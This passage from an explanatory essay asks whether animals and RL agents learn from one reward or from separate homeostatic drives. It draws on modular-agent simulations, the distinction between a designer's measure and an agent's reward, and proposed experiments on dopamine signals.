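Simulations allow a more direct comparison. In *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues simulated agents that had to keep several bodily variables near their setpoints. One kind of agent had a single learner, trained on an overall measure of how well the agent was meeting its needs. The other had a separate learner for each need. According to the 2025 review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, these separate learners competed when the agent chose an action.

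An earlier version of the work, *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), found that the modular agent learned from less experience and better handled disturbances it had not encountered in training. It also needed little of the random exploration that programmers usually add, presumably because a neglected need grows until its learner takes control and sends the agent somewhere new. In the 2023 simulations, modular agents also coped better when the environment changed, and they kept performing well as the number of conflicting needs rose.

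This is good evidence that separate learners can be useful, but it comes from artificial agents and doesn't show that brains contain them. It also isn't evidence against the as-if claim, because the modular agent was better at meeting its needs overall, and a single measure could describe that task.

An agent with separate learners still has to choose one action. One simple method is to add up the learners' scores for each action. If the hunger learner gives 5 to walking towards food and 1 to walking towards water, while the thirst learner gives 0 and 6, the totals are 5 and 7, so the agent goes to the water. This agent learns from a vector but compares actions by a single total, so whether to call it single-objective is again mostly a verbal question.

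### Evolution's measure and the animal's reward

Vamplew and colleagues accept that evolution selects for reproductive success, but point out that an animal doesn't need to represent reproduction as a goal, because its other drives lead it to reproduce anyway.

In 2009, Satinder Singh, who later co-wrote *Reward is enough*, and his colleagues Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto drew the same distinction for artificial agents. They separated the designer's measure, which scores an agent's whole history, from the reward the agent learns from. The best reward is the one that leads the agent to score highest on the designer's measure, on average, across the environments it may face. That reward can be different from the measure itself.

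Suppose we measure how many meals a squirrel eats in 100 days, and one squirrel's reward also counts only meals. With perfect foresight it would drink too, because a squirrel that dies of thirst eats nothing more. But it has to discover this, and 40 per cent of such squirrels die on the fourth day, having eaten four meals. The rest eat 100 meals each, so the average is 61.6. Another squirrel is rewarded for drinking as well as eating. It spends more time at the stream than it needs to, but it always survives and eats 90 meals, so it scores higher on average even though only meals are counted.

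The example helps both sides. The squirrel's reward was selected using one number, which fits the view that a single criterion can explain many drives. But the drives are part of what the squirrel learns from, not just steps it worked out on its way to a larger reward, because a limited learner does better with them. The measure doesn't settle whether its brain adds the two rewards together or keeps them apart. Hamidi and Deacon write that biological theories attribute the source of motivation "to cross-generational evolution", which explains where drives come from but not how the brain combines them.

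Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that an artificial agent trained on one reward might similarly develop several internal rewards. They also cite research in which splitting one reward into several related rewards helped an agent learn. But they object on practical grounds that the agent would have to change its own internal structure, so designers would do better to provide the separate rewards themselves.

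### Experiments that could settle the rest

Researchers could test the as-if claim by offering animals food, water and warmth at many combinations of hunger, thirst and cold. They could then fit a drive function to half of the choices and use it to predict the other half. Poor predictions would count against that function. If an animal in the same bodily state consistently preferred food to water, water to warmth and warmth to food, that would be stronger evidence against any single quantity. Researchers could also test for a survival budget by checking whether animals that had expected to be confined took greater risks when they turned out to be free.

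Testing the mechanism claim requires experiments with more than one kind of reward. Suppose a cue leads an animal to expect food worth 3 units, but it gets water worth 3 units instead. A brain with a single error signal would register no error, while one with separate learners would register −3 for food and +3 for water. Some older conditioning experiments favour the single signal, because experimenters could replace the expected reward or punishment with a different one of similar value without causing the usual new learning.

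However, *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors* (Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that dopamine neurons in rats fired more both when the rats got extra drops of a reward and when its flavour changed, so the neurons respond to more than the amount of reward. But two flavours don't serve two needs, and keeping track of flavours could just help an animal revalue its options when its needs change. Repeating the experiment with food and water, while controlling the animals' hunger and thirst separately, would be more informative.

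Researchers could also look for the drive in the brain. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* notes that neural activity related to bodily needs might represent either the state of the body or the drive calculated from it. The earlier table suggests how to distinguish the two. An animal with a hunger of 3 and a thirst of 1 has the same drive, about 9.06, as one with a hunger of 1 and a thirst of 3. Neurons that represent the drive should be equally active in both animals, while the activity of neurons that represent hunger should differ. If researchers found neurons that represent the drive, they could silence them. If the brain learns from a single quantity and these neurons carry it, the animals should become worse at learning about both food and water.
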